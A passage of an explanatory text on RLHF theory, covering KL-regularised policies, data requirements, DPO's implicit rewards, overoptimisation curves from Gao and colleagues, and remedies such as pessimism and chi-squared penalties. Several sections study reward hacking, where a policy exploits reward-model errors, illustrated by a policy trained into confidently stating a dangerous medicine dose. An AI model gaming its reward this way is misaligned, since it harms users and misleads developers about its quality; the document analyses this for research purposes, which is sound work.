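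Another assumption is the entropy bonus, since RLHF normally penalises distance from the reference policy instead. With a KL penalty, even a perfect reward model leads to the reference policy reweighted by human reward, not to the human distribution. For the three answers about the South African president, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the human distribution is (0.09, 0.24, 0.67). The optimal policy under a KL penalty is (0.18, 0.29, 0.53), because the reference policy already favoured the Zuma answer.

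A pure entropy bonus would avoid this, but it would favour gibberish, because most possible responses are gibberish. At β = 1, a good answer would have to score about 104 points more than the typical ten-token string to be as likely as all those strings combined. Few reward models see any gibberish in training, so we shouldn't expect them to produce such a large gap. The KL penalty removes the problem because the reference policy almost never writes gibberish.

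Even if every condition held, the policy would match human behaviour but not necessarily give the best answers. Suppose 73% of people prefer the Ramaphosa answer to the Zuma answer and no other answers exist. A policy that matched $p_H$ would still name Zuma 27% of the time. A policy that always named Ramaphosa would be further from $p_H$, but most judges would prefer it.

### How much data it takes

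Zhao and colleagues analyse the KL-regularised objective that developers use, and prove that, for small ε, a number of comparisons proportional to 1/(βε) is enough to bring the regularised loss below ε. Earlier analyses required a number proportional to 1/ε². Cutting the loss to a tenth therefore takes ten times as much data, rather than 100 times. The improvement follows from Zhao and colleagues' squared-error bound on the loss, because the squared error of a well-fitted reward model falls in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons.

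The method collects comparisons in two rounds. The reference policy writes the responses for the first round, which needs enough comparisons to estimate every score to within β. Developers then train an intermediate policy on the resulting reward model, and that policy writes the responses for the second round. Because the scores are already roughly right everywhere, the intermediate policy gives reasonable probability to any response that the final policy is likely to give. The second round therefore improves the reward model where its accuracy matters most.

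The size of the first round is proportional to $D^2/\beta^2$, where $D^2$ measures coverage. $D^2$ is the largest possible ratio of two candidate reward functions' squared disagreement on a single response to their average squared disagreement on the reference policy's responses. If it is large, two reward functions can almost agree on the reference policy's responses and still disagree sharply on some other response. Poor coverage here adds an amount of data that doesn't grow as the target ε gets smaller, whereas in earlier analyses it multiplied the whole data requirement.

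Zhao and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Their lower bound is proportional to 1/(βε) or 1/ε², whichever is smaller. The two are equal when ε equals β, so the faster rate applies only to losses smaller than β. At the β of 0.001 that Tang, Cohen and colleagues used for Llama 3, the faster rate doesn't help a developer who would be satisfied with a loss of 0.01. The first round would also need on the order of a million times $D^2$ comparisons.

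The amount of data required in both rounds also grows with $e^B$, where $B$ is the largest possible reward, because lopsided comparisons carry little information. If nearly everyone prefers one answer to another, it takes many labels to tell whether their rewards differ by 8 points or 10. When $B$ is 10, $e^B$ is about 22,000. Zhao and colleagues point out that this factor is common in RLHF theory, and it is a worst case, but it makes the theorem more useful for showing how the data requirement scales than for predicting its size. They also assume that the true reward is among the candidates and that the optimiser finds the exact optimum.

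Even with an accurate reward model, the policy must still generalise from its training prompts to new ones. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They prove an upper bound on the policy's shortfall from the optimum that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of prompts rather than comparisons. Four times as many prompts therefore halves the bound. The theorem assumes that the policy trains on the true reward, so it does not cover errors caused by a learned reward model that generalises badly.

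Li and colleagues describe each response by a list of numerical features and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them, with true weights θ*. The policy has the closed form given by its own weights θ. The gradient of the training objective is then

$$\nabla J_S(\theta) = V_S(\theta)\,(\theta^* - \theta)$$

where $V_S$ records how the features of the policy's responses vary, averaged over the training prompts. If they vary in every direction, the gradient is zero only when θ equals θ*. A finite set of prompts is then enough to recover the best policy exactly, including for prompts outside the set.

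Real prompts will probably miss some directions. For this case, Li and colleagues assume that the part of any response's features outside the covered directions shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. Replacing one training prompt then changes the result only slightly, and the $1/\sqrt{n}$ bound follows. The bound depends heavily on this assumption, which amounts to saying that new prompts soon stop involving anything the old ones didn't cover.

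Unlike most of this literature, Li and colleagues also account for the error left when optimisation stops before converging. After $T$ steps, gradient ascent adds an error of order $T^{-1/4}$, and the stochastic version, which uses one prompt at a time, adds $T^{-1/8}$. With $n$ prompts, keeping these errors as small as the error from finite prompts takes $n^2$ steps for gradient ascent and $n^4$ for the stochastic version. For 1,000 prompts, that is a million and a trillion steps. Real training may converge much faster than the bounds guarantee, but Li and colleagues tested the bounds only in small simulations.

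### Splitting the error into parts

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) includes a learned reward model and a finite set of prompts in the same bound. It also accounts for the clipping used in real training code. Developers estimate the KL penalty from ℓ, the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. A few responses have enormous log-ratios, so developers often clip ℓ to the range from −τ to τ.

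Let $\hat J$ be the value of the objective measured on $n$ prompts with $K$ responses each, using the reward model and the clipped penalty. Let $J^*$ be the value with the true reward, the exact penalty and unlimited samples. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for any fixed policy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\hat J - J^*| \le (1 + 2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right) + C\sqrt{L} + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\,|\ell - \ell^{\tau}|$$

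where $\ell^\tau$ is the clipped log-ratio. The part with the square roots of $n$ and $nK$ is sampling error. With 1,000 prompts, four responses to each, β = 0.1, τ = 5 and 95% confidence, it comes to 0.14. Writing more responses to the same prompts reduces only one of the two square roots, so if every response costs the same, the bound favours using as many different prompts as possible.

The reward-shift error is $C\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the reward model's average squared error on the kind of data it trained on, and $C$ measures how much that error could grow on the policy's responses. If the prompts are the same and the reference policy wrote the reward model's training responses, $C^2$ is the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the policy's responses. For example, if the policy drops responses that held half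 of the reference policy's probability and doubles the probability of the rest, the ratio is 2 for every response it gives, so $C$ is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4.

$C$ grows quickly as training goes on. The average of a ratio is at least the exponential of its average logarithm, which here is the KL divergence, so

$$C \ge e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

At 10 nats from the reference policy, $C$ is at least 148. If the reward model's typical error on its own training distribution is 0.1, the bound on the reward-shift error reaches 1 by the time the policy is 4.6 nats away, and it guarantees nothing from there because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Best-of-n with 1,000 samples reaches about 5.9 nats. The actual error may be much smaller, because $C$ allows for the possibility that the reward model's errors are concentrated on the outputs the trained policy produces.

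The KL-clipping error is β times the average amount that clipping removes. More data doesn't reduce it, because clipping changes the objective. A higher threshold reduces it but increases sampling error. Tang and colleagues show that the best threshold clips a fraction of responses equal to twice the sum of the two square roots. In the example above, it would clip the most extreme 14%.

| Term | Where the error comes from | What reduces it | Can developers measure it? |
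|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A limited number of prompts and responses | More prompts, more responses, a lower τ | Yes, the bound needs only $n$, $K$, β, τ and δ |
| Reward shift | Errors in the reward model, which may grow as the policy moves away from its training data | A more accurate reward model, or comparisons of responses like the policy's own | No, because the true reward is unknown |
| KL clipping | The difference between the exact and the clipped penalty | A higher τ | Yes, they can estimate it from the log-ratios of sampled responses |

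$L$ is therefore the only term that depends on the reward model's generalisation, but developers usually can't measure it. As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, people's choices between pairs of responses don't usually determine $L$. $C$ is also difficult to measure. When the reference policy generated the training responses, developers can compute the ratio for each response they sample, but a few rare responses with huge ratios can dominate the average. When the responses came from many different models, or the prompts have changed, developers may not be able to compute the ratios at all. Researchers who use a gold reward model can measure $L$ directly, which is one advantage of that artificial set-up.

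The bound applies to the estimated value of a policy, so a small bound means developers can trust their measurements, but the policy could still be far from the best one available.

### Does the theory carry over to DPO?

DPO starts from the closed-form policy and solves it for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. Developers can therefore put the log-ratio into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of a score and train the policy directly on human comparisons. The trained policy is then also a reward model, whose implicit reward for a response is $\beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. For the president question, the policy (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) and the reference policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) give implicit rewards of about −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97 at β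 = 1. These are the original scores of 0, 1 and 2 minus a constant.

Qiu and colleagues write that results about RLHF with a reward model "naturally transfer to DPO", since DPO implements the closed-form solution to the same problem. This is right if the comparisons determine the reward of every response. With less data, the outcome depends on how the model extrapolates to responses that nobody compared, which differs between the two methods. An explicit reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole response, whereas DPO's implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios for individual tokens. This difference changes which responses are linked in the network that Qiu and colleagues use, so the reward's uncertainty may shrink at a different rate.

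Zhao and colleagues note a further obstacle, which is that their theorem requires bounded rewards and DPO does not bound its implicit reward. With a separate reward model, developers can guarantee bounded rewards by clipping its scores. Suppose DPO trains on a single comparison, in which the careful answer beat the Zuma answer. A policy could cut the probability of the Zuma answer from 0.5 to one in a billion and that of the careful answer from 0.2 to 0.01. The gap between their implicit rewards would be about 17 points, so the DPO loss would be almost zero. Yet the policy would give the careful answer less often, and 99% of its responses would be ones that no annotator had compared.

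Experiments confirm that explicit and implicit reward models generalise differently. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons from the training dataset, where the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments. That share rose to more than 90% on comparisons from other datasets. Across five settings with this kind of distribution shift, the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

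Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a more mixed pattern with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat, and measured their ranking accuracy on several kinds of test data:

| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held out | 75% | 65% |
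| The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 67% | 60% |
| Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |

The implicit model was worse on chat but clearly better on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues may not have seen this reversal because the other datasets they tested were mostly chat, summaries and answers to questions. So the evidence doesn't support a general rule that implicit rewards generalise worse, though they do seem to do worse when familiar content is reworded.

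Razin and colleagues explain this by working out how one training step changes the score of an unseen response. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assume that training changes only the model's last layer. For an explicit reward model, the change in the score of a new response $\bar y$ is proportional to

$$\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y^+} - h_{y^-} \rangle$$

where $h$ is the model's internal representation of a prompt and response, $y^+$ is the response the annotator chose and $y^-$ is the one they rejected. If a paraphrase of the chosen response has a similar representation, its score rises too, even if the two have no words in common.

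For an implicit reward model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. Making one word more likely at a given position makes the alternatives less likely, including synonyms. Training on a chosen response can therefore lower the score of another response that means the same thing. In a simplified case with one-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model ranks pairs of unseen tokens no better than chance, while an explicit one can rank them correctly if its representations are good enough.

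A small experiment produced an even larger effect. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models almost always preferred the wrong paraphrases.

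Some researchers had suggested another explanation, that an implicit reward model is at a disadvantage because it has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. On new networks, the implicit reward model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, even though it produced no correct routes when asked to.

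In DPO, the reward model and the language model are the same network, yet that network can rank responses correctly and still almost never produce a correct one. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if training raises the total probability of correct responses by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If that factor is 1,000 and the reference policy produces a correct response once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy may produce one only once in a billion. The same limit applies to the optimal policy for an explicit reward model that scores correct responses δ points above incorrect ones.

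For this reason, we can't tell from ranking accuracy whether DPO or RLHF with a separate reward model produces better language models. Razin and colleagues describe that question as related to but distinct from their own. They suggest that DPO's reliance on particular words could contribute to a difference in performance between the language models the two methods produce, but they didn't compare those models.

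Lin and colleagues did compare policies, though they trained both with DPO. They took a 2-billion-parameter model already trained with DPO and trained it further on its own responses, using either an explicit or an implicit reward model to pick the better ones. After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one. This is direct evidence that the reward model that generalised better also produced the better language model, but it comes from one small model on one benchmark.

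Qiu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on three tasks, counting how often each trained policy beat the model it started from. With a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons, PPO did better on open-ended conversation (72% against 66%) and grade-school mathematics (57% against 47%), but DPO did better on summarising dialogues (62% against 58%). GPT-4 both labelled the training comparisons and judged the results, so these win rates reflect how well each method learned GPT-4's preferences. PPO's lead in mathematics was smaller when answers were scored for correctness (43% against 41%).

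## How can a reward model that is accurate on average still produce a bad language model?

A reward model's average error depends mostly on the responses the reference policy writes often. If the reward model badly overrates a response the reference policy almost never writes, the average barely changes, but training can turn that response into the policy's usual answer. The guarantees for two nearby reward models avoided this problem because ω covers every possible response, but developers can only measure averages.

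### One response in a million

Suppose a user asks for the safe dose of a medicine. Nearly every response the reference policy might write is acceptable, with a gold reward of 0, and the reward model correctly scores it 0. One bad response confidently states a dangerous dose. The reference policy writes it with a probability of one in a million. Its gold reward is −1, but the reward model scores it +2. This is an error of 3 points, so the average error over the reference policy's responses is 0.000003.

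Testing would probably miss the mistake. Even if the reference policy generated 40,000 responses to this prompt, the chance of including the bad one would be only 4%.

The optimal policy's multiplier, $e^{r/\beta}$, is 1 for acceptable responses. At β = 1, the bad response's multiplier is $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the policy produces it about seven times in a million. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The bad response then has a weight of 485, compared with a total of 1 for the acceptable responses, so the policy produces it 99.8% of the time.

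| β | Probability of the bad response | KL divergence (nats) | Average score | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 4.6 | 0.76 | −0.38 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 13.8 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

The KL penalty fails here because it grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability. Making a one-in-a-million response nearly certain produces a KL divergence of about log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 1.38 points, less than the 2 points the response gains in reward. In general, a response with reference probability $p$ gets most of the probability once its score exceeds the others' by more than β log(1/p). At β = 0.02, the value in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, a lead of 0.28 points is enough for a one-in-a-million response, and 0.55 points for one in a trillion.

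Best-of-64 would almost never return the bad response, because that response would appear among the 64 samples in only about one of every 15,600 runs. Best-of-n can't multiply any response's probability by more than n, and it would need about 693,000 samples for an even chance of drawing this one. Policy-gradient training can miss it too, since it reinforces only responses that the policy samples.

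Any particular long response is much rarer than one in a million, so it's more realistic to treat the bad response as a class of responses that share a flaw and have a combined probability of one in a million. If they all score 2, the calculation is the same.

The direction of the error also matters. If the reward model had scored the bad response −4 instead of +2, it would still have been wrong by 3 points and its average error would still have been 0.000003, but no policy trained on it would give the response. Training makes a policy more likely to give overrated responses and less likely to give underrated ones, but the average error ignores whether a response was overrated or underrated.

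### How coverage multiplies the average error

Let $e(y)$ be the reward model's error on a response. The trained policy's average error is the reference policy's average with each response reweighted:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e(y)| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,|e(y)|\right]$$

The trained policy's error is therefore at most the reference policy's error times the largest probability ratio. In the dose example at β = 0.1, the reference policy's error is 0.000003 and the largest ratio is about 998,000, so the bound is about 2.99 points.

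The largest ratio can be enormous because of a single response that hardly matters, so theorists often use the average ratio over the policy's responses instead. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, call this average a coverage coefficient. It equals 1 for the reference policy and grows as the policy moves towards responses that the reference policy rarely writes, so a high coefficient means poor coverage. When the prompts are the same, the reward-shift bound of Tang and colleagues multiplies the reward model's root-mean-square error by a factor $C$ equal to the square root of this coefficient. In the dose example, the coefficient is about 996,000, so $C$ is 998, and multiplying it by the root-mean-square error of 0.003 again gives 2.99. The bound is exact here because the whole error falls on the response that training makes common. If the reward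 model were wrong by the same amount on every response, the average error wouldn't grow, however high the coefficient. Coverage therefore limits how much harm the errors can do, but the actual harm depends on which responses they affect.

New prompts can add to the problem. Tang and colleagues show that $C$ is at most a factor for the change in prompts times a factor for the change in responses. Suppose medical questions make up 1% of the prompts in the reward model's training data but 10% of users' prompts, and the mix is otherwise unchanged. The prompt factor is then about 1.35. With a response factor of 1.41, the error is at most about 1.9 times the training error.

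No cleverer method can remove coverage from the problem entirely. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider every method that has access only to the reference policy and an imperfect reward model. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is ε, then for any such method there is a case in which it falls short of a policy with coverage coefficient at most $C$ by at least

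$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The result holds for values of $C$ from 16 up to the largest that any policy can have. With ε = 0.1 and $C$ = 100, the shortfall is at least 0.25, and more computation doesn't reduce it. But here $C$ describes the good policy that developers hope to match, and a policy that gives only acceptable answers to the dose question has a $C$ of almost exactly 1. So the harm in that example is avoidable and comes from how the KL objective uses the reward model.

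### Proofs that low error is not enough

Theorists measure the harm as regret. For language models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) defines regret as a policy's shortfall from the best policy within the same KL limit, divided by the gap between the best and worst policies within that limit. This definition builds on *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2024), which argues that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

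The dose example extends to any β. Suppose the bad response becomes rarer, so that p shrinks, and the reward model scores it 2β log(1/p). Its odds under the optimal policy are then 1/p, so the policy gives it almost every time. The average error still approaches zero, because p falls much faster than log(1/p) rises. Low average error alone therefore doesn't guarantee low regret, even with a KL penalty at a fixed β.

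The construction works only if scores can grow without limit. If all scores lie within a range $R$, the optimal policy can't multiply any probability by more than $e^{R/\beta}$, so a small enough average error does guarantee a good policy. But the required error can be too small for any feasible test to confirm. With a range of 2 and β = 0.1, guaranteeing that the trained policy's average error stays below 0.01 requires an average error below $2 \times 10^{-11}$ on the reference policy's responses.

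Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that a reward model fitted to data can produce a poor policy. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, then recovers the weights in every direction that the comparisons cover. Yet they construct a problem with four responses in which always picking the highest-scoring one earns an expected true reward at least 0.1 below the best policy's, however many comparisons the developers collect. A more cautious use of the same data makes this shortfall shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

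Huang and colleagues (2024) study a similar problem, but with a KL penalty. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half of the time. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons, and one of them is worth 1. Every other response is worth 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The comparisons then give no evidence about which rare response is better, and the reward model may score the wrong one higher.

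If it does, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time and earns an average gold reward of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy. It was impossible to identify the good rare response from the data, but there was enough data to tell that the safe response was worth giving. In this case, raising β to 0.145 mostly solves the problem, since the policy then gives the safe response 94% of the time. Huang and colleagues extend the failure to every value of β with a more elaborate construction.

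A stricter requirement is that training on the proxy should never lower the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. They prove that when policies can vary continuously, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

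A reward model can rank every pair of individual responses correctly and still favour a worse policy. Suppose three responses are truly worth 0, 1 and 2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. A policy that gives the best response 40% of the time and the worst 60% of the time has an average score of 1.2 and a true average of 0.8. A policy that always gives the middle response averages 1 on both. Switching from the second policy to the first would therefore raise the average score but lower the true average. For a single prompt, the only useful proxies that avoid this problem are the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

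Skalse and colleagues also prove that considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help. Choosing from a finite list does help, because for any true reward and any such list of policies that don't all behave identically, there is an unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true reward. A developer choosing among ten saved versions of a language model would be in this position, but a learned reward model isn't guaranteed to be unhackable.

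Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues (2024). Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

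Even this standard doesn't rule out the dose problem. Suppose half of the acceptable responses are worth 0.5 instead of 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. The correlation between score and gold reward is then above 0.999. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy still gives the dangerous dose 87% of the time, and its average gold reward is −0.80, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy.

### What it costs to restore the guarantee

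These results show that failures can occur when the rewards and data are chosen to produce them. They don't show how often real reward models fail in this way. Still, treating real errors as random would be too optimistic, because training makes overrated responses more likely. Developers can get a guarantee in several ways, each with a drawback.

The simplest remedy is to keep the policy close to the reference policy. At β = 1 the dangerous dose stays rare, but so does any excellent response that the reference policy rarely writes. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how far a given amount of data allows a policy to move from the reference policy. In their model, the useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If 1% of responses are relevant to a given prompt, 300,000 comparisons support about 8.7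 nats, and ten times as many support only 2.3 nats more. The reward gain grows even more slowly, with the square root of the KL divergence.

The model assumes that comparing two responses provides no information about any others, so a reward model that generalises well might support a larger move away from the starting policy. But a KL limit is a weak safeguard against any particular bad response. With a limit of 8.7 nats, the policy could still give the dangerous answer to the dose question about two-thirds of the time.

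Developers can also improve coverage by using a partly trained policy to write the responses for new comparisons, as in Zhao and colleagues' two-round method. At β = 0.2, about 2% of responses to the dose question are dangerous, so 100 new pairs would contain about four of them. A reward model trained on those labels could correct the mistake before developers lowered β further. This requires a new round of human labelling each time the policy changes, and it works only if the annotators recognise the dangerous dose. If the responses' confident tone convinces them as well, the new labels will repeat the error.

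Pessimism makes do with the existing data. Instead of a single estimate of the reward, Zhu and colleagues keep every reward function that fits the comparisons reasonably well. They value each policy by the lowest average reward that any of those functions gives it, and choose the policy with the highest such value. Write $\hat J(\pi)$ for this cautious value and $J(\pi)$ for the true one. If the true reward is among the functions they keep, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

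$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi^*)$$

for any other policy $\pi^*$. The shortfall from $\pi^*$ is therefore at most $J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)$, which depends only on how well the data cover $\pi^*$. With ordinary training, the shortfall also depends on how much the reward model overrates the trained policy, and nothing in the data may limit that.

Pessimism gives up good responses that the data don't cover. If the comparisons leave open whether a rare response is worth −1 or 2, the method treats it as worth −1, even if its true value is 2. The method also needs the set of plausible reward functions, which is easy to describe for weighted sums of features but not for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that penalising distance from the original policy could be a practical substitute. A later result from Huang and colleagues casts doubt on this, at least when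 the penalty is KL divergence.

The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose is a penalty based on chi-squared divergence, which grows with the coverage coefficient itself. Making the dangerous dose nearly certain costs 1.38 points under a KL penalty at β = 0.1. Under the chi-squared penalty it costs about 50,000. The optimal policy is then

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

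where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of the dangerous response rises by a factor of 21 instead of 485 million, so the policy gives it 21 times in a million. Developers can get a similar effect in DPO by adding the probability ratio to its logarithm in the loss, a change of one line of code.

The same limit of 21 would apply if the rare response really were worth 2, so the policy would miss almost all of that gain. Lowering β raises the limit, but the best β depends on the reward model's true error and on the coverage of the policy that developers want to match, and they usually know neither. If they knew both in the dose example, they would set β to about 0.003, and the policy would give the dangerous response 0.07% of the time.

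Huang and colleagues (2025) apply the same penalty without any training. Their method draws many responses and accepts one at random, with a probability that rises with its score. They tested it on grade-school mathematics questions with the small language model Phi-3-Mini, drawing up to 8,192 responses per question. With a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the language model on its own, while the pessimistic method left it roughly unchanged. With a stronger reward model of 7 billion parameters, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The comparison favours the pessimistic method because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but didn't choose the best n for best-of-n. A smaller n might have avoided much of the loss with the weak reward model.

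## How does the strength of optimisation change how much reward error reaches the language model?

Light optimisation against a reward model usually improves a policy, even if the reward model is fairly poor. Stronger optimisation finds more responses that the reward model overrates, until the gold reward stops rising and often falls. How soon this happens depends on the reward model's size and training data, the optimisation method, and how large the reward model's rarest errors are.

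### The gold reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this question, using a gold reward model in place of human raters. One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A policy with 1.2 billion parameters generated many answers, and a proxy reward model with only 12 million parameters picked the best. From 10 answers it picked "A sponge", and from 100 it picked a claim that a tornado is a swirling cloud of air. Between the first pick and the second, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

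Single questions are erratic. From 30,000 answers the proxy picked a pothole, which has a slightly higher gold score than the sponge. Averages over many questions follow smooth curves, which Gao and colleagues describe in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The average gain in gold score is

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a_{\text{bon}} - b_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a_{\text{RL}} - b_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

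for best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively, in units of the gold scores' standard deviation. The coefficient $a$ sets how fast the gold score rises early on, and $b$ sets how fast the reward model's errors eat into the gain.

Gao and colleagues give the fitted coefficients only in graphs. The round values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ are enough to show the shape of the best-of-n curve:

| Responses drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
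|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

Choosing the best of four responses already achieves nearly two-thirds of the largest possible gain. The gain peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, which here is a KL divergence of 16 nats, or about 24 million responses. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly after its peak, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at the peak, or 7.4 times the KL divergence there.

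Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula still fitted. The evidence for their reinforcement-learning formula is weaker. They chose it because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives, and they concede that it probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. A response that scores one point higher on the proxy is then better by the gold score, on average, by

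$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points. If the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, 80% of every increase in the proxy score is real, however hard one optimises. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. A reward model might learn that longer answers are better, for example, because that was true of every answer it saw. This is their interpretation, and they didn't test it directly.

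Gao and colleagues found that, with 90,000 training comparisons and the same policy, $b$ fell steadily as the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score began to fall. Some of that advantage may come from the set-up. They warn that experiments of this kind probably underestimate overoptimisation more severely as the proxy approaches the gold model's size.

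More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, since reward models trained on fewer did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times left the gold score unchanged, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially. Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters reduced the gain from optimisation but barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

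### What best-of-n costs in KL divergence

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, comes from a short argument about ranks. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's responses that score lower than a given response. For a single random response, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, it has density $n u^{n-1}$, which is also the factor by which best-of-n changes that response's probability. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor:

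$$\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of n.

The argument assumes that no single response has much probability. Otherwise, the formula is only an upper bound, which is how *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) presents it. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the true divergence levels off while the formula keeps growing. The same happens with the question about the South African president. If the careful answer scores highest and the reference policy gives it 20% of the time, the divergence can't exceed log 5, or about 1.6 nats, however large n is. The formula should be close for long responses, because any one long response usually has very little probability.

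Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some of this divergence doesn't affect quality. For example, a policy that began every answer with the same phrase would move far from the reference policy without getting better or worse. A safe KL limit for best-of-n is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for PPO. The two methods look much more alike when one plots the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

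### What a KL penalty adds

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with several strengths of KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence from the starting policy, a stronger penalty raised the proxy score but didn't measurably improve the gold score. The stronger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, which had the same effect on the gold score as ending the run early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. PPO also limits the size of each update, which slows the policy's drift even without a penalty.

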